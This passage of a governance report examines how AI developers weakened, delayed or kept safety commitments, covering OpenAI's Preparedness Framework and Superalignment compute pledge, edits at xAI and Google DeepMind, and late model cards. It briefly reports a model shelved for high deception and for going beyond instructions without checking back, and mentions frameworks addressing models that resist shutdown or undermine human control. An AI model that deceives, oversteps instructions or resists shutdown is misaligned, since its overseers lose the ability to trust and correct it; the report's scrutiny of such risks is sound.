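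| Further training | Only if safeguards bring the grade down to high | Halt until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards, then train with safeguards in place | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and its largest run until 28 August, but continued other work |
| Release | Only if safeguards bring the grade down to medium | Only if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | OpenAI released Astra in September and planned to limit access for advanced cyber work |
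| Outside checks | Independent audits | Outside tests if OpenAI finds them warranted and feasible | OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and AI safety organisations |

The beta was much stricter about preparation. It gave the example of OpenAI forecasting a Critical cyber model six months ahead and stopping its training until the safeguards were ready. With Astra, OpenAI reached its conclusion after a few days of test results, when some work on the model did not yet meet the new security requirements. This would have broken the 2023 promise if Astra had been Critical under the 2023 definition, but it may not have been, because exploiting flaws in many hardened systems falls far short of exploiting them in all software. The 2025 definition made OpenAI act sooner, even though the beta imposed stronger duties.

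Under the 2025 rule on training, OpenAI could end a halt once it had "specified" the safeguards a Critical model needs, provided that it then used them during development. It listed stricter controls on the day it first raised the alarm, so it could argue that any required halt was over almost at once. But the Framework describes safeguards in detail only for High models, and OpenAI has not added a standard for Critical ones, so outsiders have no published standard for judging whether a partial pause was enough.

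The two versions' rules for release are more similar than they look. In the beta, OpenAI suggested restricting a model to trusted users as one way to lower its grade. A model that refused most dangerous requests would also have done well when OpenAI repeated its tests. OpenAI might therefore have been able to release Astra under either version.

OpenAI weakened its promise in April 2025, then kept most of the weaker version even though that meant delaying a leading product, holding back its largest training run and paying for more monitoring. Anthropic had by then removed its general pause commitment, so the Astra decision is the best evidence so far that such a promise can affect what a company does. But the delay lasted weeks, and OpenAI restarted the training run, which was for future versions of Astra, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

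### GPT-6.1 Astra and the missing rewrite

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release, and the company confirmed this the same day.

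OpenAI shelved a new model that "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems. The model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, so the improvement had not carried over reliably to the next version.

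Neither version of the Framework sets a level of deception at which OpenAI must withhold a model. Under the 2025 version, a low rate of deception can count as part of the case that a model with dangerous capabilities is safe, but OpenAI decides how low the rate must be. For GPT-6.1, it set a standard strict enough to stop a product, which the published text did not clearly require. This was a smaller sacrifice than withholding Astra altogether, because customers could already use GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

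OpenAI had promised on 18 August to "evolve" the Framework to cover the new safeguards. Journalists called this a rewrite, but OpenAI gave no date. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that companies should have to document their safety case before continuing any major reinforcement learning run, and that OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify such practices. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's current safeguards and said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

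OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Framework by early December 2026. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical, but Astra reached that level first. That statement was not a firm promise, and the August promise has no deadline. But the monitoring, the offline training and the 35-second stop are not in the Framework, so OpenAI could drop any of them without revising it.

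Outsiders also have to rely on OpenAI's word for most of what happened in August. They don't know how much of Astra's training continued, when the model first became capable of these attacks, or whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the release. OpenAI keeps a record of the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendations, but the public has no such right.

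## Changes of wording at Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Anthropic and OpenAI made their biggest changes by rewriting whole policies and publishing their reasons. Changing one or two words can also weaken a promise. If a company changes "we will notify the authorities" to "we may notify the authorities", the sentence still looks like a safety measure, but the company can decide not to notify anyone without breaking it. Google DeepMind and xAI (now SpaceXAI), Elon Musk's AI company, both made edits like this in 2025 and explained few of them. Both companies also made some promises stricter in the same documents.

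### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, recorded many of these edits in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study of the twelve published frameworks. The study compared them with standard practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 weighted criteria in four areas: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what it does about them, and who is responsible. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it is willing to accept, perhaps as a number of deaths. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion it does not mention and 100 percent if it meets the highest possible standard.

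Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, based on the version of its policy that still contained the pause commitment. OpenAI scored 33 percent, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20, xAI 16 and Cohere, the lowest, 8. The median was 18 percent. The researchers call their standard aspirational, which partly explains the low scores. But a company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had on each criterion would score 54 percent, so most of them could do much better by adopting provisions that other companies already have.

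The study scores documents, not conduct, so a careless company with a detailed framework outscores a careful one with a vague framework. This affects the rankings. Meta finished slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which also considers things like safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best wording came from a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, came third, and the study discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

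The researchers deliberately score "may" lower than "will", so a lower score after an edit means the written promise became weaker. The scores don't measure whether the company's staff changed what they do.

### From "would" to "may" at xAI

In its *Risk Management Framework (Draft)*, published in February 2025, xAI said it would test the safeguards of its Grok models with "both internal and qualified external red teams". If it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm, it "would immediately notify" law enforcement. If leaving a system running made a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably more likely, xAI "would temporarily fully shut down" that system.

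xAI published the final version, its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), on 20 August. It says the company "may notify" law enforcement if it decides this is warranted, and "may temporarily fully shut down" a dangerous system. It omits the draft's promise to have outsiders test the safeguards. xAI says only that it may show outside testers unredacted versions of its publications, which the draft had already offered.

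The draft was weaker than its firm language suggests, because it applied only to future models that xAI had not yet begun to develop and so did not bind the company to anything at the time. The August version covers models that people were already using. The draft's limits on dangerous abilities were also placeholders, written as "X%" with an example beside each.

In August xAI replaced the placeholders with two fixed limits. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted biology and chemistry queries, and lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. The limit on lying is lax, since a model that lied in 49 percent of cases would pass, but both limits are firmer than anything in the draft.

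The comparison is less favourable to xAI on cyberattacks. The draft's example limit for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, was 30 percent, and xAI wrote that safeguards would be adequate only if a model stayed within the stated thresholds. The August version has no limit for hacking, and in it xAI writes only that a model's test results "may" affect which safeguards it uses. Grok 4 came out in July, between the two versions, and Stelling and colleagues report that it exceeded the draft's limits on cyber tests. They call those limits specific thresholds, which is too strong, because the draft gave only a placeholder with an example. Still, xAI dropped its suggested hacking limit just after releasing a model that would have exceeded it.

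### xAI's later versions

xAI revised its framework again on 30 December 2025 to comply with a new Californian law. The *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) kept both numbers and adopted the law's definition of a catastrophe. That definition starts at more than fifty people killed or seriously injured, whereas earlier versions concentrated on events that could kill more than a hundred. The threshold for financial damage stayed at $1 billion.

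xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), a much larger rewrite, took effect on 30 June 2026 and borrowed its vocabulary from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. In it, xAI promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and adds harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks. The company also says it "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. This is the firmest rule in any of the four versions, and unlike the old limits it covers development as well as release.

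But xAI decides what is acceptable, and the parts of the document about assessing and accepting risk don't name the tests xAI uses and no longer contain either of the 2025 numbers. In 2025 an outsider could run MASK on a Grok model and compare the result with xAI's limit, but the 2026 rule has no figure to compare it with.

xAI's view of the danger had changed in the meantime. In both 2025 frameworks, it wrote that its models were worse at hacking than a human professional, and that it therefore relied on training them to refuse. In June 2026, it wrote that leading models could already give attackers meaningful help in developing and carrying out attacks.

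### What Google DeepMind removed

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. Stelling and colleagues criticise edits made between version 2.0, dated 4 February 2025, and version 3.0, dated 22 September 2025. The table shows the main edits. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a model's severe risks are low enough.

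| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for speeding up AI research | Progress accelerates substantially "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | Progress accelerates substantially "from historical rates" |
| Threshold for help with major cyberattacks | The model cuts attackers' costs by "an order of magnitude or more" | The model gives "sufficient uplift" to cause additional severe harm |
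| Threshold for help with weapons | The model helps an attacker with few resources to cause a "mass casualty event" | The model helps attackers with low to medium resources in "reference scenarios" |
| Who reviews decisions | Bodies such as three named councils | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Safety case after release | It "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |

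The old numbers were not very precise, since "2x" was only an example and the speed of AI progress is difficult to measure. But a reader of version 2.0 knew roughly what Google DeepMind meant and could have objected if AI had doubled the pace of research and the company had not responded. Under version 3.0, the company can say that the acceleration is not yet substantial. The change to the weapons threshold is harder to judge, because the new threshold includes better-resourced attackers but depends on scenarios that the framework does not describe.

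Version 2.0 also said that Google DeepMind's response "may" involve "putting deployment or further development on hold until adequate mitigations can be applied", which was not a firm promise. Version 3.0 omits this sentence, though Stelling and colleagues do not list the omission among the changes they identify. Under version 3.0, a model that could help with weapons or cyberattacks needs adequate safeguards against misuse only before release outside the company. Google DeepMind can continue developing the model without them, but it still needs adequate security for the model's weights.

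### Comparing risk with competitors

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to consider other companies' models when deciding whether its safeguards are good enough for a release. The stated reason is that if those models are similarly capable and poorly protected, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may likewise take other companies' models into account. According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta's first framework went further, because a model reached a threshold only if it would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible.

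The study overstates how new this was at Google DeepMind. It quotes a blunter phrase about competitors that does not appear in version 3.0, and it reports that version 2.0 had no such provision. But Google DeepMind had already warned in version 2.0 that its adoption of the whole framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Version 3.0 dropped that vaguer but much broader escape clause and added a narrower one that the company can use in any ordinary release decision.

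### What Google DeepMind added

Version 3.0 was stricter in several ways. Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It also widened its rule on safety cases. Version 2.0 required internal approval of a safety case only before general release, which left out releases to restricted groups of users. Version 3.0 requires approval before any outside release of a model that has reached a threshold. For models that could speed up AI research, it also requires approval before large-scale use inside the company.

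Press coverage could easily have led readers to think that the framework had only become stricter. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) opens with the framework's new attention to models that resist being shut down. In Google DeepMind's announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) did not mention the missing numbers and wrote that the company had "sharpened" its thresholds to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. The published definitions are not sharper, although the scenarios that staff use may well be.

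Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) followed on 17 April 2026. It introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, so the company must assess some risks earlier. One of these thresholds covers models that might be stealthy enough to undermine human control. The framework also recommends stronger protection of model weights against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI researcher considers the update a meaningful improvement overall but finds the new governance section thin, because readers still don't learn who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

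Two small edits in version 3.1 loosened Google DeepMind's commitments. The company had promised to update the framework at least once a year, and now promises only to review it. It may also skip the full capability assessment for low-risk releases, for example to a few trusted testers, if it judges that the release would be acceptable even for a model that had reached a threshold. That exception is sensible, but it partly reverses the wider coverage of version 3.0. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* web page still listed 3.1 as the latest version in late July 2026.

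### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

On the day in February 2025 that it published version 2.0, Google also changed its AI Principles, which cover far more than severe risks. It deleted a list of applications that it had said it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The list had been in the principles since Google adopted them in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage.

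Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other goals, supports national security. The new principles still promise human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. But they replace a list of things Google would not do with a general aim, so Google can now build a weapon and argue that it is lawful.

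This change was much larger than any of the edits to the framework and far easier to notice. Newspapers reported it at once because a promise not to build weapons is easy to understand. Google publicly cited rivalry between countries as its reason, and did not argue that the old list had been a mistake in 2018. Other companies have also moved closer to the military. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that its reviewers flagged the industry's turn to military uses as an emerging risk.

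### Meta's second framework

Meta renamed its framework in the second version. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or stop a model. Loss of control was a new category, according to a summary of Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. *Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework Is a Sign*, from the technology site CalcSnippets, dates the announcement to 8 April 2026. Meta also introduced a Safety & Preparedness Report on whether its safeguards work in practice, starting with its model Muse Spark.

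Meta therefore strengthened its promises in at least one area where the whole industry had been weak. In Stelling and colleagues' study, the median score for measures against loss of control was 6 percent. The Future of Life Institute moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth in its broader rating in the summer of 2026.

### Did practice weaken too?

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company can make its public text vaguer while its internal practice stays the same or improves. There is some evidence of this at Google. The framework no longer mentions the councils, but Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2026) names a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases. It also describes an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company. At xAI, the August 2025 framework that dropped the promise of outside testing also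 cites independent assessments of its models' hacking abilities. These assessments did not test whether the safeguards would hold, but they show that xAI was using outside testers without promising to.

The law gives companies another reason to write vaguely. In California, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own published framework. A cautious lawyer might therefore change "will" to "may" throughout, even if the staff intend to keep doing everything they did before.

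But the reply has a serious weakness because a company whose practice had deteriorated could say the same thing. Outsiders relied on the wording because they could not see the practice, and they will not notice if a later manager drops an unpublished rule.

A change log that gave reasons would help distinguish the two cases. If Google DeepMind had written that it removed "2x" because nobody could measure the pace of research that accurately, other researchers could have judged whether that was true. The company has explained a change before, when it dropped a risk category, the ability of models to act autonomously, in version 2.0. It said in a footnote that its new section on deceptive models covered most of the danger. Version 3.0 has a section called "Past Updates and Changes", but it lists only the dates of the earlier versions.

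Version 3.1 does list its changes, but it gives no reasons for them and leaves out both edits that loosened the text. Anthropic's 2024 change log similarly left out the broader competitor clause. Companies can choose what to include in their own logs, so someone still has to compare the versions line by line. SaferAI did this carefully for two companies, but missed a sentence about pausing and misquoted another.

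On the available evidence, several promises at Google DeepMind and xAI weakened in 2025, in that outsiders can now check less than they could before. Nothing in these documents shows that Google DeepMind also became less careful in practice. There is slightly more reason to worry that xAI did, since it fell from fourth place to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's rating and received a failing grade. But that rating takes published frameworks into account, so it is not fully independent evidence of how careful xAI is in practice.

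If Google's internal reviews are as strong as the company suggests, it could easily restore much of the lost detail. It already names its review bodies in a report on AI responsibility and could name them in the framework too.

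## Promises that were not carried out or came late

A company can leave a promise's wording unchanged and still break it by acting late or not at all. By the end of 2024, the companies that had signed the White House commitments had published evidence that they had carried out about half of what they promised. Six of the sixteen original Seoul signatories still had no full safety framework in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Google and xAI each released a leading model in 2025 weeks before publishing a safety report on it, although both published reports sooner for later models.

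### The White House commitments at the end of 2024

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the most thorough check of those commitments. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) that September, and Apple in July 2024.

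The eight commitments are too general to mark simply as kept or broken, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no questions based on phrases from the official text. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, became three questions about whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question, and the whole team settled their disagreements. A company got a point only if material it had itself published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

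The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than fifteen months to act, so the two-month head start explains little of the gap. The researchers suspect that the first group's normal business practices already fit the commitments better. If so, part of its lead comes from things those companies would have done anyway.

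The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two points each out of three, and only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme against insider threats. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where eight companies scored zero. This is more surprising, because a reward works only if people know about it.

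A company may have scored zero because it did nothing or because it did not disclose what it did. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and they have good reasons not to detail how they guard their weights. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to guard. But at least one company had published evidence on each of the three questions about weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

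Some of the scores are too generous. The promise to mark AI-generated sound and images scored highest, at 92 percent, partly because companies that make no models for generating them got full marks. Every company got a point for joining a forum for sharing safety information because all sixteen belonged to the same government consortium. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

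The scores on public reporting are the most informative because the companies had promised to publish, so failing to do so counts against them. Even OpenAI missed two of the seven points, the ones for describing its main model's limitations and suitable uses.

The study covers a single date, so it cannot show whether the companies were becoming more or less careful. In July 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories about their progress and reached similar conclusions, but it relied on the companies' own short answers, so comparing the two results does not establish a trend. Google's score of 77 percent predates its best-known lapse by three months.

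### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul signatories' promise was easier to check, because they had to publish a safety framework before the summit in France, which opened on 10 February 2025. At first the deadline seems to have worked. METR compared three companies' policies in August 2024 and counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025 (METR, 2025). Two were from Magic and Nvidia, which had joined after the Seoul summit. The other ten were from the sixteen original signatories, so 63 percent of that group had published one. This is close to the 61 percent of companies that met their emissions targets for 2020, although writing a document is far easier than cutting emissions.

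The Midas Project (2025), a small nonprofit that monitors AI companies, judged the results more harshly. Nine days after the deadline, it reported that ten of the sixteen companies had not publicly met the commitment in full. Its grades ranged from a B- for Anthropic to an F for six companies. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, cites the same tracker in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) and divides the sixteen into six that had fully met the commitments, four that had partly met them and six that had fallen short.

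The Midas Project assessed what the frameworks said as well as whether they existed. It counted Meta and xAI among the ten failures, although both had published something. Meta's framework promised to protect its models against theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which gives Meta a lot of discretion. xAI had published only a draft, and its final version came more than six months late. Someone could reasonably give Meta a better grade, but the companies that published no framework are harder to excuse.

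The table shows where all twenty signatories stood in December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Status | Original signatories | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) | |
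| Published no framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, Minimax |

The number of companies that had published was still twelve, the same as in March. Companies hurried to publish before the summit, but none of those that missed the date published in the following nine months. Mistral is the most striking of these because it is Europe's leading AI company. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked it last for safety among the companies it rated.

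### Models released before their safety reports

AI companies usually describe a new model's abilities, limits and safety tests in a document called a model card or system card. Companies mainly use these cards to carry out the promises they made to the White House and at Seoul to report on their models. Neither pledge set a deadline for the report, but a report published weeks after a model's release cannot help anyone decide whether to use the model in the meantime.

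Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and said it beat competing models by "meaningful margins". The newsletter Transformer noted that the announcement did not mention safety. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later there was still no report (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

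Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, about three weeks after releasing the model. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported that an expert on AI governance called the card "meager" and "worrisome". Google explained in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it publishes one detailed technical report for each family of models, after the models become generally available. Gemini 2.5 Pro was officially still a preview. The longer report followed in late June.

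That explanation describes Google's normal procedure, but it is a poor excuse for the delay. The public could already use the model, and calling it a preview did not make it any less capable. In August, sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments and asking it to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, quotes the company's reply that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute had been among the model's testers. In April, the company had not answered Fortune's question about government testing, although the Seoul signatories had promised to explain how outsiders were involved.

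xAI took longer and explained less. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a card and did not answer Fortune's questions about whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. A researcher at Anthropic called the missing report "reckless", according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch and the same day as the company's final framework. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* describes it as xAI's first model card, so users of earlier Grok models had never had one.

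OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after the tool's release in early 2025, and it decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because o3 and o4-mini did better on many tests. This may be a fair reading of the White House commitments, which covered only models more powerful than the "current industry frontier". However, the commitments give GPT-4 as an example of that frontier, so "current" could mean July 2023, in which case OpenAI owed the public a report on any model that clearly surpassed GPT-4. It could also mean the day of each release, which would let a company skip the report for any model slightly weaker than the best one available.

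In May 2026, OpenAI promised in its Frontier Governance Framework to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four areas, including loss of control. The Midas Project found that OpenAI had published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had published other assessments of these models under its Preparedness Framework, but that framework has no separate category for loss of control. The company may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. It told Fortune it was confident that it had complied with the California law that now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

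### Why the promises were easy to miss

The White House did not arrange for anyone to check whether the companies kept their promises. Wang and colleagues consider this the main flaw in the commitments. They suggest, among other remedies, that each company publish a report six months after signing, listing what it has done about each promise. Such a report would have taken little work, and people would have noticed if a company didn't publish one.

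Academics, journalists and small nonprofits did the checking, with no right to see the companies' internal information. Soon after xAI published its safety framework in August 2025, it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that violated the framework's terms, according to Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. AI Lab Watch, which tracks the companies' safety practices, noticed the evidence in xAI's own documents.

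Vague wording also made the promises harder to check. The two researchers who scored the White House commitments initially disagreed on 117 of their 480 scores, and they attribute much of this to ambiguous language. One commitment, for example, has companies "empowering trust and safety teams" without explaining what that involves. The researchers gave the point to only two companies, Google and Inflection. Stelling and colleagues likewise say that vague promises in the safety frameworks make it difficult to determine whether a company has kept them. When a promise has several reasonable readings, a company can choose the easiest one and truthfully say it believes it has complied, as both Google and OpenAI did.

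Companies that missed the Seoul deadline also faced very few consequences. The commitments included no penalty, and the International Telecommunication Union's report covers the results in a single sentence. The promise fell due at the Paris summit, which was also a poor place to enforce it. The American vice president, JD Vance, argued there for putting growth ahead of safety, and the American and British governments refused to sign the summit's declaration.

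Gemini 2.5 Pro got far more attention, probably because it was a famous company's best model and journalists had a specific document to ask for. Google published the model's first card a week after Fortune's article about the missing report. The article may have sped up publication, but Google had already said that a report was coming. In the study of emissions targets, too, a few well-known companies got bad press for missing a target, while hardly anyone noticed the other companies that missed theirs.

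### Promises kept without enforcement

Companies did keep many of these promises even though nobody could force them to. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had published evidence for 25 of the 30 points in the White House study. The eight signatories that make sound or image models averaged 84 percent on marking those models' output, and six of them help run an industry group that sets standards for such labels. Anthropic has published safety documentation for every model since Claude 2, according to the news site Forkast.

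Most of the promises that nearly every company kept were easy to keep or useful to the companies. All sixteen signatories described what their models could do, which also helped advertise them. This roughly fits Downs's account. But OpenAI and Anthropic also signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly, though they gained less from this and the testers might have found something embarrassing. None of the other fourteen companies had published evidence of sharing non-public safety information with the government.

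Both companies with the most noticeable delays in 2025 also improved. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) appeared in November, the same month as the model, and contains more information than the company's earlier cards. That month Google DeepMind also published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate report on the model's severe risks. It published the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* in February 2026 and the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* in May 2026.

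xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, again without a card, but this time the card followed within a week. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated 14 July, devotes more pages to the model's usefulness than to its safety. Even so, it includes results on hacking, biology and resistance to jailbreaks, and it gives the model's hacking ability separately from its tendency to refuse harmful requests, so that good safeguards do not hide a dangerous ability.

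California's law took effect in January 2026, so legal pressure may partly explain SpaceXAI's faster reporting. Google improved two months before the law took effect, which is better evidence that a company will correct a lapse voluntarily, although Google knew the governor had already signed it.

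## Safety teams, promised resources and departures

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of its existing computing power to research on controlling superhuman AI. The team leading that research reportedly got far less, and OpenAI dissolved it ten months later. Since then OpenAI has closed two more teams that dealt with the consequences of advanced AI, and reportedly split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. Some of the work continued elsewhere in the company, but it is hard to say how much because hardly any figures on safety staff or spending are public.

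### What 20 percent could mean

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, about two weeks before the White House commitments. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. OpenAI explained in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that its alignment methods relied on human supervision, which would stop working once models were much smarter than people. The team had four years to solve this problem. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human and then run it on vast amounts of computing power, so their progress depended on getting that computing power.

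OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence. "Secured to date" based the amount on what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promise would shrink as a share of the company's total whenever it bought more chips. OpenAI did not explicitly reserve the computing power for the new team, and it expected many teams to contribute to the work. It also did not say how it would spread the 20 percent over the four years.

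In May 2024, six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent. One of them said OpenAI never explained how to calculate the amount (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The promise could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

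OpenAI allocated computing power every quarter, and researchers could request more between allocations. According to Kahn's sources, managers routinely rejected the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team still published some research, such as a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

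In April 2026, The New Yorker reported that four people who had worked on the team or closely with it estimated that it got 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving its better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputes. Mowshowitz, who quotes the article in *OpenAI #16*, considers the promise massively broken.

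The percentages are shares of different totals, so it doesn't follow that the team got a tenth or a twentieth of what OpenAI had promised. The 20 percent is a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The 1 to 2 percent is apparently a share of everything the company had while the team existed, which was probably more. If the total had doubled, the team would have been getting 2 to 4 percent of the July 2023 amount. That is far below 20 percent a year and somewhat below 5 percent a year, but it would fit a plan to deliver most of the computing power at the end.

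There is no sign that OpenAI had such a plan. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she had expected OpenAI to deliver the rest later, she could have told him so. OpenAI could also have argued that other teams had used part of the 20 percent, but it did not respond to Fortune's questions.

OpenAI therefore fell short of the pledge, probably by a wide margin, although the evidence comes mostly from anonymous former insiders. The company may have benefited from the pledge anyway, which Leike described to The New Yorker as "a pretty effective retention tool". Researchers who stayed because of the promise did so before they could know whether OpenAI would deliver the chips.

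This promise required resources from the first day, whereas a promise to pause requires nothing of a company until a model becomes dangerous. That difference helps explain why it failed before anyone was close to building the superhuman systems it was meant for.

### The end of Superalignment

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Sutskever voted for the dismissal. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting computing power got worse after this. Another said it had existed from the beginning. Both accounts may be right, since in Sutskever the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its share.

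Sutskever and Leike announced in mid-May 2024 that they were leaving. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining team members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs at the company. According to Goldman (2024), Bloomberg reported that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

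Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and replied that the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work as its models improved. They described an approach based on rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop, which Kahn summarises as putting much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theoretical methods for making future ones safe. That strategy is defensible, but OpenAI had promised the 20 percent for work on future models, arguing that methods suited to its current models would fail with much smarter ones.

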